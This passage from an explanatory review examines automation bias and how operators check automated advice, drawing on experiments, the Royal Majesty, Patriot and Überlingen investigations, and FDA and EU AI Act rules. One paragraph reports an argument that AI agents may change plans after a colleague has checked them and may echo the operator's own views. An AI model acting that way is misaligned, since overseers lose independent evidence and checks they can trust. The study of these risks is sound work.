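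At a narrow passage, the vehicle stopped and prompted the operator to let it continue or take over. Its camera showed a clear path. In half of the cases analysed, the drone's earlier picture also showed a clear path, and in the other half it showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Participants took over in 31.8 percent of the cases where the pictures conflicted and 7.6 percent of those where they matched. They did not take significantly longer to decide when the pictures conflicted.

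The path was clear in all of these cases, so taking over was unnecessary. In about two-thirds of the conflicts, participants correctly relied on the vehicle's live picture. They rated the reliability of the vehicle's information 5.7 out of 7 and the drone's 3.2. Even so, only three said they would have preferred a system without the drone's view, and most of the others valued it for planning ahead.

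Several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference between the two views, so operators can tell whether the scene may have changed. This would help when the older source is wrong, as it always was in the experiment. But it could mislead an operator if the drone's picture showed a hole that was visible from above but not from the vehicle's camera on the ground.

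### Teams that work with AI agents

None of these experiments gave a whole team a modern AI aid that was sometimes wrong. The flight crews had a simple program that announced events, the pairs with shared gaze had no adviser, and the intensive-care doctors worked with a researcher who followed a script. So there is very little direct evidence about how a trauma team or control-room crew would work together to check a language model's guidance.

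Recent theory suggests one way such teams might differ from these pairs. Team situation awareness means that the members' pictures of a situation are similar enough for them to act together. Researchers usually assume that members correct misunderstandings as they keep exchanging information. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that this may fail with AI agents, which can revise their plans as they work. An agent may change a plan after a colleague has checked it, while the rest of the team believes that someone has checked the new version.

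Lou and colleagues also point out that an agent can infer its user's preferences and adapt its answers to them. If so, when the agent agrees with an operator, it may partly be repeating the operator's own view, and a colleague who hears both the operator and the agent may have less independent evidence than it seems. Their argument is theoretical and concerns one person working with one agent, so it is unclear how it applies to larger teams.

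## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators study crews who had ships or lives at risk, unlike the crews in the experiments. They can often use recorders, logs and testimony to reconstruct what an aid displayed, what other evidence was available to the crew, how much time the crew had and what they did. The aids in the three cases here are older than language models, but their operators also had to decide whether to check the guidance against other evidence.

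### The Royal Majesty: checks that repeated the error

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, traces the error to a loose cable.

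The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna came apart about an hour after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known one using only heading and speed. The estimate left out wind and current, which pushed the ship west at an average of about half a mile an hour. The autopilot steered by the estimate, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track.

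The receiver chirped for one second when it switched to dead reckoning. From then on it displayed "DR" and "SOL", the latter meaning that it had no valid satellite position. But the letters were very small, the receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' usual seat, and the installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark.

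The officers had about 33 hours to discover the error, so lack of time doesn't explain why they missed it. Every hour, the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the captain required. But the officers took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that the electronic map used, so the chart and the map always agreed, and the hourly check couldn't reveal the error.

For more than a day, the warning letters were on the receiver's display each time an officer read the coordinates. All three officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. The NTSB inferred that they had read the numbers without attending to the letters. The officers had seen the same letters many times before, during brief GPS interruptions, and may have learned to pay little attention to them.

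The autopilot continuously calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning, compared it with the GPS position, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. This check was sensible while the GPS receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the two positions were almost the same and the alarm did not sound.

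That silence misled the officers because earlier interruptions had usually set off the alarm and made the map jump about, so a steady map and a quiet alarm seemed to mean that the GPS was working. The alarm was supposed to back up the status letters on the receiver, but the officers had come to rely on the alarm instead. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, a term from a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry.

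The same chart room also had Loran-C, an older, independent system that uses radio signals from stations on land, and it showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found the two about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the GPS position would already have been about 14 miles wrong if the ship drifted at a steady rate. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

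The chief officer came closer to an independent check when he looked for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. A target appeared on the radar about when and where he expected it. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck far to the west of the lanes, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. Although the radar was working, the dot on the screen fitted both the ship's assumed position and its actual one, just as a falling oxygen graph in the cabin simulation fits both a blocked valve and a leak.

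The captain asked about this buoy three times. The chief officer eventually reported that the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar, but he did not say that he had been unable to confirm which buoy it was. The captain was a persistent second checker, but his evidence came from an officer who trusted the GPS and from a chart and a map that both depended on it.

Much stronger evidence appeared in the last two hours, when the second officer was on watch. He never found the next buoy. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He told the captain that he had seen the buoy, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar had perhaps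 not picked up the buoy.

His behaviour looks like the strong form of automation bias, because he knew that an expected buoy was missing and still trusted the GPS. A missed radar echo might reasonably have explained one missing buoy, although he had found the buoys by eye and by radar on earlier trips. It could not explain the red lights. According to the NTSB, he would have seen Nantucket on the radar if he had changed its range from 6 to 12 miles.

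The depth alarm also failed to warn the officers. They normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship. In harbour they set it to zero so that it wouldn't sound constantly, and nobody had changed it back. At the usual setting, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act, the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment. Dividing the blame this way seems fair, because the officers could have exposed the error with one careful look at the Loran-C, but the equipment hid the failure and made their routine checks look more independent than they were.

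### The Patriot shootings: a minute to decide

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, so the Patriot crew thought they were the target. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British military board of inquiry's findings, published in 2004.

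The Patriot crew did have one check, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed without the aircrew knowing. An answer would have shown that the object was friendly, but silence could mean either a missile or an aircraft with broken equipment. Headquarters could have provided a wider picture of the aircraft in the area, but some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived.

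The board also criticised the computer's rules for being very broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. Waiting was therefore the best way to get new evidence, but it could have killed the crew if the object had been a missile.

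The second shooting came on 2 April, when a Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without an order to fire. On his account, nobody made a decision to fire, so there was no point at which someone would have checked the target before deciding.

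In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had planned for. In Iraq, however, Patriot units dealt with nine ballistic missile attacks while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 for each attack.

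With those numbers, most missile warnings could be false even if the computer rarely misclassified friendly aircraft. Suppose that every flight passed a Patriot radar once and that the computer misclassified only one in a thousand friendly aircraft as a missile. It would report more than four false missiles for each real one. An operator who knew only that the computer classified 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft correctly would trust its missile warnings far too much.

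The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. More control would have helped in the second shooting, if Scharre's account is right. It would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado less, unless they also had better evidence. That crew used the only check available to them and it misled them, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty ignored a good source for a day.

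### The Überlingen collision: two advisers, opposite advice

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks other aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If another aircraft comes too close, the system first announces "traffic". If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so that if one crew receives an advisory to climb, the other receives one to descend.

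On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and was working at two screens while his colleague rested. The display that should have warned him of the conflict had been switched off for technical work, and a faulty telephone system had taken up much of his attention as he dealt with a late arrival at another airport. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute almost second by second in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

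| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems announce traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
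| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had followed their system correctly.

The five people in the Tupolev's cockpit had been watching the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute before the first alert. When the advisory to climb came, a copilot with no duties on this flight pointed it out. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot repeated the advice shortly before the collision, but the instructor outranked him and had already decided to descend.

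The controller had less reliable information than the collision-avoidance system. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and he did not know about either of the system's advisories because the equipment did not send them to the ground automatically. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left, and the instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky.

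The crews could not settle the question by looking out of the window either. Both probably saw the other aircraft's lights, but at night and at high altitude they had no reference for judging its height. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second. The BFU calculated that the other aircraft would have looked small until the last few seconds and then grown very quickly, when it was too late to turn away.

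The system also could not correct the situation once the Tupolev was descending. It can reverse its advice when a crew does the opposite of what it advised, but only under certain conditions, including that the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in height. The two aircraft descended almost together and never met these conditions.

### Why pilots now follow the system

The controller's instruction would probably have worked if neither aircraft had carried TCAS. According to the BFU, the Tupolev's descent would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. A rough calculation shows that either the controller or TCAS alone could have kept the aircraft apart, but the combination was fatal. The calculation assumes that a crew responds to an advisory after five seconds and then climbs at the advised 1,500 feet a minute. It uses the length of the descents from the actual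 flights.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends, as TCAS advised |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised | About 700 feet apart | About 1,800 feet apart |
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed | About 1,100 feet apart | Collision |

The Tupolev's crew could not know what the Boeing would do. Climbing was safe whether or not the Boeing's crew followed their own system, but descending was safe only if they ignored it. The main argument for following the advisory is that it is half of a joint plan, and a pilot who flies a different manoeuvre can make the other half dangerous.

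At these altitudes, TCAS issues its advisory about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and its designers assume that pilots respond within five seconds. Pilots who first discuss the advisory with a controller may have too little time left to carry it out. The BFU concluded that crews at that point have no better basis for a decision than what TCAS provides.

The rules in force in 2002 did not make this clear. International rules let pilots use their best judgement, and the manufacturer of TCAS described it as a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the main protection against collisions but prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS advisory. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The BFU listed the contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, and thought it understandable that the instructor had considered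 his decision correct.

Pilots in the United States had already learned to put the advisory before the controller's instruction. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a training page for pilots, notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now agrees. Under its revised procedures, pilots respond to an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground still take priority.

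Under this rule, the pilot monitoring still checks whether the aircraft is climbing or descending as fast as the system requires. This shows whether the crew is following the advice properly, not whether the advice is right. The pilots also look for the other aircraft, but they don't wait to find it before following the advice.

Crews do not always follow the rule. In an incident that Swiss investigators reported on in 2013, a crew first followed the advisory and then went back to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft passed as little as 50 feet apart vertically and about 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

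The Überlingen collision shows that a human check on a machine does not always add safety, although the instructor's override was not quite a check, because he had not compared the TCAS advisory with the evidence and found it wrong. He had already started to follow the controller's instruction when TCAS contradicted it, and the BFU assumes that he would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The human override failed, and the crew would have had little information for a careful check in 36 seconds.

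The TCAS rule doesn't suit every aid used in a hurry. TCAS deals with one narrow problem, measures the other aircraft's height better than anyone in the cockpit can, and coordinates its advice with the other aircraft. A language model that suggests a drug dose usually has no such advantages. The doctor may have information about the patient that the model lacks, and rejecting the dose doesn't put another patient at risk in the way that ignoring TCAS can endanger the other aircraft.

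### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports explain well how a check can fail, but they can't show how much checking reduces risk. Investigators rarely examine voyages where an officer ignored the Loran-C and the ship arrived safely, or where an officer noticed a discrepancy and corrected the course. The Royal Majesty had sailed with its GPS for three years before the accident, and the officers' trust in it had presumably done no harm on most of those trips.

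Suppose investigators find that crews skipped a check in 80 percent of accidents. This sounds like strong evidence for checking, but it depends on how often crews skip the same check when nothing goes wrong. If *s* is the share of accidents in which they skipped it and *p* is the share of all comparable occasions, the risk after skipping, relative to the risk after checking, is

[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

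If crews skipped the check in 80 percent of accidents, the link between skipping and risk depends on how often they skip it overall. If they skip it half the time, an accident is four times as likely after skipping as after checking. If they skip it 80 percent of the time, an accident is equally likely either way. If they skip it 90 percent of the time, an accident is less than half as likely after skipping, perhaps because crews check mainly when they already suspect trouble. An accident report adds at most one case to the accident figure and doesn't show how often crews skip the check overall.

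Accident reports also leave out most of the times when following the machine was right. As the earlier calculation showed, to decide whether an aid makes work safer you need its error rate and the operators' error rate without it, and a report on one accident gives neither. Ships also ran aground before GPS, so the Royal Majesty's grounding can't show that they were safer without it, and the NTSB did not argue that they were.

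Hindsight can also distort how readers judge an accident. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew the outcome of a historical episode judged it more predictable than people who did not know it did. Readers of an accident report also know the outcome. In the account of the Royal Majesty, the misidentified buoy, the missing buoy and the red lights appear within a few paragraphs of one another, but on the ship they were hours apart, and the officer who saw the red lights did not know that his colleague had never confirmed the first buoy.

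Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by asking what each person knew at the time. The NTSB did this when it investigated the grounding of the Royal Majesty. Almost two hours before the grounding, fishermen tried to tell a cruise ship by radio that it was in an unusual place, and the position they gave was the Royal Majesty's true position. The call was not urgent, came in the middle of a conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position far from where the second officer thought he was. The NTSB judged it reasonable that he had not responded, though the call looks like a clear warning in hindsight.

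*Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) begins its review of the German investigation with a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. Such a timeline makes the Tupolev crew's decision easier to understand, because the controller advising them could not yet see the Boeing's descent.

Even a careful reconstruction often can't establish what people looked at. The NTSB had to infer from testimony that the officers had read the coordinates without noticing the letters beside them, and the chief officer's account of the Loran-C shows how unreliable testimony can be. The Überlingen recorders captured the crews' words and control movements, but not where the pilots were looking or why the instructor trusted the controller more. The BFU offered several possible reasons for the instructor's decision but could not choose between them.

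## Trials of ways to preserve checking, and what the rules require

Accident investigators can recommend a remedy, but they seldom find out whether it works. Researchers can test a remedy by giving operators wrong advice and counting how often they catch it with and without the remedy. They also need to count how often operators reject correct advice. Few trials do both, and several measured trust, time spent looking or an overall score instead.

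### Highlighting what the operator has missed

A system that tracks operators' gaze might help them notice changes they would miss because they were looking elsewhere. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Hyun-Gee Jei and colleagues tested such a system with 25 military students, who each commanded simulated missions to bring a convoy through hostile territory. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. When the enemy shot down a drone, for example, the student had three seconds to look at the relevant part of the display. If the student didn't, the system showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink.

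Each student completed one mission with these cues and one without. Half of the score depended on the convoy's condition at the end, and the rest on speed and on reporting late air strikes. Students scored significantly higher with the cues overall, but the difference appeared only among those who had done the mission without cues first.

Practice could explain this pattern. Suppose practice adds 10 points to anyone's second mission and the cues also add 10. Students who get the cues second then score 20 points higher with them, while students who get them first score the same both times. The cues may have helped everyone equally, or they may have helped only people who already knew the task, as Jei and colleagues suggest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

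The result provides little evidence about checking, because no student received wrong advice and the score didn't record whether students noticed each change. Students also made their first decision after an interruption no faster with the cues, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

The cues are a second aid that operators may come to rely on. If the system usually points out what they miss, they may assume they have missed nothing when it gives no cue. Students spent a median of about 13 seconds looking at the convoy's health with the cues, compared with 19 seconds without them. Jei and colleagues think the convoy needed less watching because it was doing better, but the same difference would appear if students had left some of the scanning to the system. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to let the system miss a change and see whether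 the operator caught it.

The system reacts only when an operator fails to look, so it would not respond when an operator looks at something without taking it in. It also depends on good calibration, which failed for two of the 25 students in the command-centre study.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to make operators record their own judgement before the aid shows its answer. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about the case. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this remedy with advice that was sometimes wrong.

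In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also assessed each case, and in the last one its assessment contradicted the statements. Half of the participants gave their judgement before they saw the AI's assessment, and then confirmed or changed that assessment. The others did the two steps in the opposite order. The table shows how many were right in the case where the AI was wrong.

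| Step | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, without the AI's assessment on the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

Participants who judged first made much better first judgements, but many then abandoned them. The remaining difference, 43 versus 34 percent, was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the true effect could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points worse to 25 points better.

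Few of those who went wrong adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with it and 32 chose a medium probability. The wrong advice seems to have made them unsure more often than it persuaded them. In a hospital, an unsure doctor might examine the patient again or call a colleague, which could help if there is time. The participants had nobody to ask and no further evidence to collect.

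A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, was better able to detect a benefit but found none. People's first judgements were again better when they had not yet seen the wrong assessment. But 21 percent of those who judged first later accepted at least one of the AI's three errors, compared with 24 percent of the others. About 30 percent of each group corrected all three.

Other experiments gave more support for judging before seeing advice. In one by Green and Chen (2019), on predicting which defendants would miss court or be arrested again, people were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate. Agudo and colleagues describe another, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Those who judged before seeing wrong advice were more accurate and followed it less. However, the forcing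 functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested also made people follow correct advice less. In the trauma simulation, an early judgement likewise protected emergency clinicians from the aid's errors but kept them from using its corrections.

In time-critical work, the delay is often the bigger objection. In the control-room example, a five-second check exposes 60 percent of wrong diagnoses, and each one it misses wastes 600 seconds. Suppose working out a diagnosis first takes 20 seconds and raises the share exposed to 90 percent. With an aid that is wrong 2 percent of the time, this saves another 3.6 seconds on average but takes 15 seconds longer. The extra time is worthwhile only if the aid is wrong more than about 8 percent of the time, or if a missed wrong diagnosis wastes more than about 2,500 seconds.

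Judging before seeing the AI's advice adds almost no delay when the operator has to wait anyway. A trauma team can commit to a plan while the ambulance is on its way, and a control-room operator can name the likely fault while the aid is calculating. Designers who want people to judge first should look for these waiting periods before they add a compulsory pause.

### Explanations that make the answer cheaper to check

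In most experiments, people have not caught more of an AI's errors when it explained its answers, though designers often hope they will. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that checking many explanations takes about as much effort as doing the task itself, so people have little reason to use them.

Five online studies with 731 people in total tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start. A simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time suggested one. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. An attentive person could find every error by following the path.

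In small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the highlighted path as without it. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the path reduced the number they accepted. Mazes that size are slow to solve by hand, but following a line through them is still fairly quick. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found a larger reduction when the explanation was easier to use. A highlighted line takes less effort to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right", which the reader has to trace through the maze. People also accepted fewer errors when a correct answer paid more.

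This agrees with the rule for a single check. In the control-room example, a five-second check is worthwhile if the aid is wrong at least once in 72 diagnoses. If an explanation shortens the check to one second without making it less effective, checking is worthwhile even if the aid is wrong only once in 360.

The explanation comes from the AI, so it is not independent evidence, but it helps by directing the person to evidence the AI did not supply, here the wall. Checking the wall may settle only part of the question. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit.

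In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) extend the argument to earlier research. They sorted 29 results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five results with verifiable answers, including studies of trivia questions and the maze task. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answers and confidence scores.

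Most of the unsuccessful explanations listed or highlighted the features that had most influenced the AI. If a doctor sees that a patient's age and blood pressure led an AI to predict a complication, the doctor learns something about the AI's reasoning but not whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld think that for most real tasks, no explanation makes an answer easy to verify.

The pattern is striking, but the researchers sorted the studies after the results were known, and the verifiable tasks differed from the others in many ways. Their standard is also strict, because an aid can save lives in an emergency even if the team using it does no better than the aid alone.

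Later work mostly supports them. The fuller display in the experiments with uncrewed vehicles still required people to compare a chart with a map, and it did not reliably help them reject wrong advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals.

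Romeo and Conti also report that people are less complacent when they put more effort into verification, while an earlier review found more automation bias when verification was harder. These findings are compatible, because people may be unwilling to make the effort that a hard check requires, and an easier check lets them verify more with the same effort.

A control-room aid could show what the operator should see if its diagnosis is right. Along with "blocked oxygen valve", it might display "flow should be near zero and the tank level steady" next to the live readings, so the operator would no longer have to work out the prediction. None of the trials described here tested this.

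### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so security organisations use threat image projection, a method in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software shows that the threat was fictitious and records the result. This gives screeners practice and shows supervisors how many threats each person finds.

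People are likely to miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated luggage missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group gave people short bursts of images with many targets and told them after each image whether they were right. People then missed fewer targets in the next stretch, where targets were rare and they received no feedback.

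Those experiments tested people searching without an aid. An operator checking an AI's advice has a similar problem, because a good AI is seldom wrong, but may respond differently to planted errors. The nearest evidence is from the cabin simulation, where students who had already met a wrong diagnosis caught more of the later ones. The simulation tested the effect of a single failure at the start of a session and did not test repeated surprise checks over months.

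Planted errors are also harder to use safely in emergency work than in security screening, where missing a fictitious gun lets no real gun through. A doctor who accepts a planted recommendation for too high a dose could give it to a patient. A hospital would need a reliable way to intercept the order, or would have to use simulations and recordings of past cases, where staff may take more care because they know they are being tested.

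Planting errors frequently also makes the aid appear less reliable. If an aid is wrong 1 percent of the time and its operators plant errors in another 4 percent of its advice, people will learn to check it as if it were wrong 5 percent of the time. The extra checking is useful when a missed error would be disastrous, but it may take more time than it saves when mistakes are easy to reverse.

Planted errors can provide a measure of how often an operator catches mistakes, which ordinary work does not, because someone knows the right answer in advance. The measure is rough unless many errors are planted. If an operator catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. If the operator catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent.

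### Fewer reviews when the operator is busy

An operator who receives more advice than anyone could check needs a way to choose what to check. Many systems send a person the cases where the AI is least confident, regardless of how busy that person is. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes also considering the operator's workload. The proposal is untested, and the paper describes its central claim as a hypothesis.

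In one proposal's example, a submarine crew member handles combat systems and also watches for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The proposed system would estimate workload from data the submarine already records, without sensors on the operator. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three changes of course, speed or depth within an hour, would count as high load. The system would then handle more alerts by itself and show the operator only the riskiest step of an AI's reasoning. At quieter times, the operator would review more. If the submarine could communicate safely, the system could also send difficult cases to specialists on shore.

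The proposal fits the rule for a single check, since checking is more disruptive when it takes someone away from urgent work. But an attack may also do the most harm during a busy period. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate the risk of attack separately and give the operator more alerts when that risk is high, even under heavy load.

The AI's own confidence would still partly determine whether the right cases reach the operator, so a confident error could pass without review just when nobody has time to look for it. Conklin and colleagues also warn that operators may learn to approve whatever the system shows them. They propose recording every alert the system handles alone and regularly requiring a person to review a sample. Unlike planted errors, the sampled cases have no known answer, so the reviews alone would not show how many mistakes the operator misses.

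The workload estimate needs testing too. In the Berlin sleep experiment, students checked the aid more after a night awake, so operators who seem to be in worse condition do not always check less. To support the proposal, researchers would have to show that the submarine's data predict how well people catch wrong advice, and that sending them fewer cases improves the result.

### What American guidance says about urgent advice

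US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on this exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when they make decisions about a patient.

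In the version of its guidance issued on 29 January, FDA (2026) says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. The software therefore remains a device under FDA oversight. This doesn't ban the software or oblige clinicians to check its advice, and the guidance is not legally binding.

FDA had treated urgent software in much the same way in 2022, but under the third criterion, which concerns whether the software supports clinicians or directs them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that FDA still does not define "time-critical". In FDA's examples, software that estimates a patient's general risk of a heart attack or similar event may escape enforcement, but software that predicts such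 an event within the next 24 hours may not. FDA's idea of urgency therefore seems to extend well beyond decisions made in seconds.

FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people can't adequately consider other information. The experiments support this less firmly than FDA suggests, since time pressure made people follow aids more in some studies but not in others. FDA's caution is still reasonable, because a person with no time to check can't catch an error even if urgency doesn't increase their bias.

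The opposite assumption, that clinicians with enough time and information will review the advice properly, is more doubtful. In the trial in Pakistan, a chatbot's wrong advice misled many doctors even though they had plenty of time and other resources to consult.

Much of the information that FDA recommends providing is about the software in general, such as how the developer built it, what data it used and how it performed in studies. This helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software and a doctor recognise a patient for whom it may work badly, but it does not show whether a particular recommendation is right. FDA also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. By Fok and Weld's argument, this should help more, because the doctor can check those data against the patient or the chart.

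### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the output.

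These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or sort emergency patients by urgency. Software like the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen would probably fall under it. It is less clear whether an AI adviser in an industrial control room counts as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrows the meaning of "safety component", and being one is one way a system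 can count as high-risk. Its explanatory text excludes systems intended only to assist the user, but includes those intended to prevent or reduce danger. An adviser's classification may therefore depend largely on how the company describes the product's purpose.

Requiring that overseers can remain aware of automation bias makes sense only if awareness helps them resist it. In the experiments, many of the students in Berlin who had been warned and the doctors in Pakistan who had AI training still followed wrong advice, so there is little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. The warnings may have prevented some errors, but the studies had no unwarned group for comparison.

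The power to override is useful only if people use it at the right times. The intensive-care doctors stopped some safe doses as well as unsafe ones, and the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen overrode a system that was right. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system but doesn't specify how often they should be right when they do. A company could provide a prominent stop button without knowing whether its users can recognise an error. Testing users with deliberately wrong advice would give better evidence of effective oversight than showing that the button works.

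Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately checked and confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Since both people must agree, either can stop a wrong match, but together they will also reject more correct matches than one person would. That may be worthwhile if it avoids detaining the wrong person. The second check adds less if both people look at the same blurred picture or leave the work to each other. The experiments with pairs suggest that feedback on each person's own performance helps keep them from leaving the work to each other. The word "separately" in Article 14 allows such feedback, but the article does not require anyone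 to record how many wrong matches each person catches.
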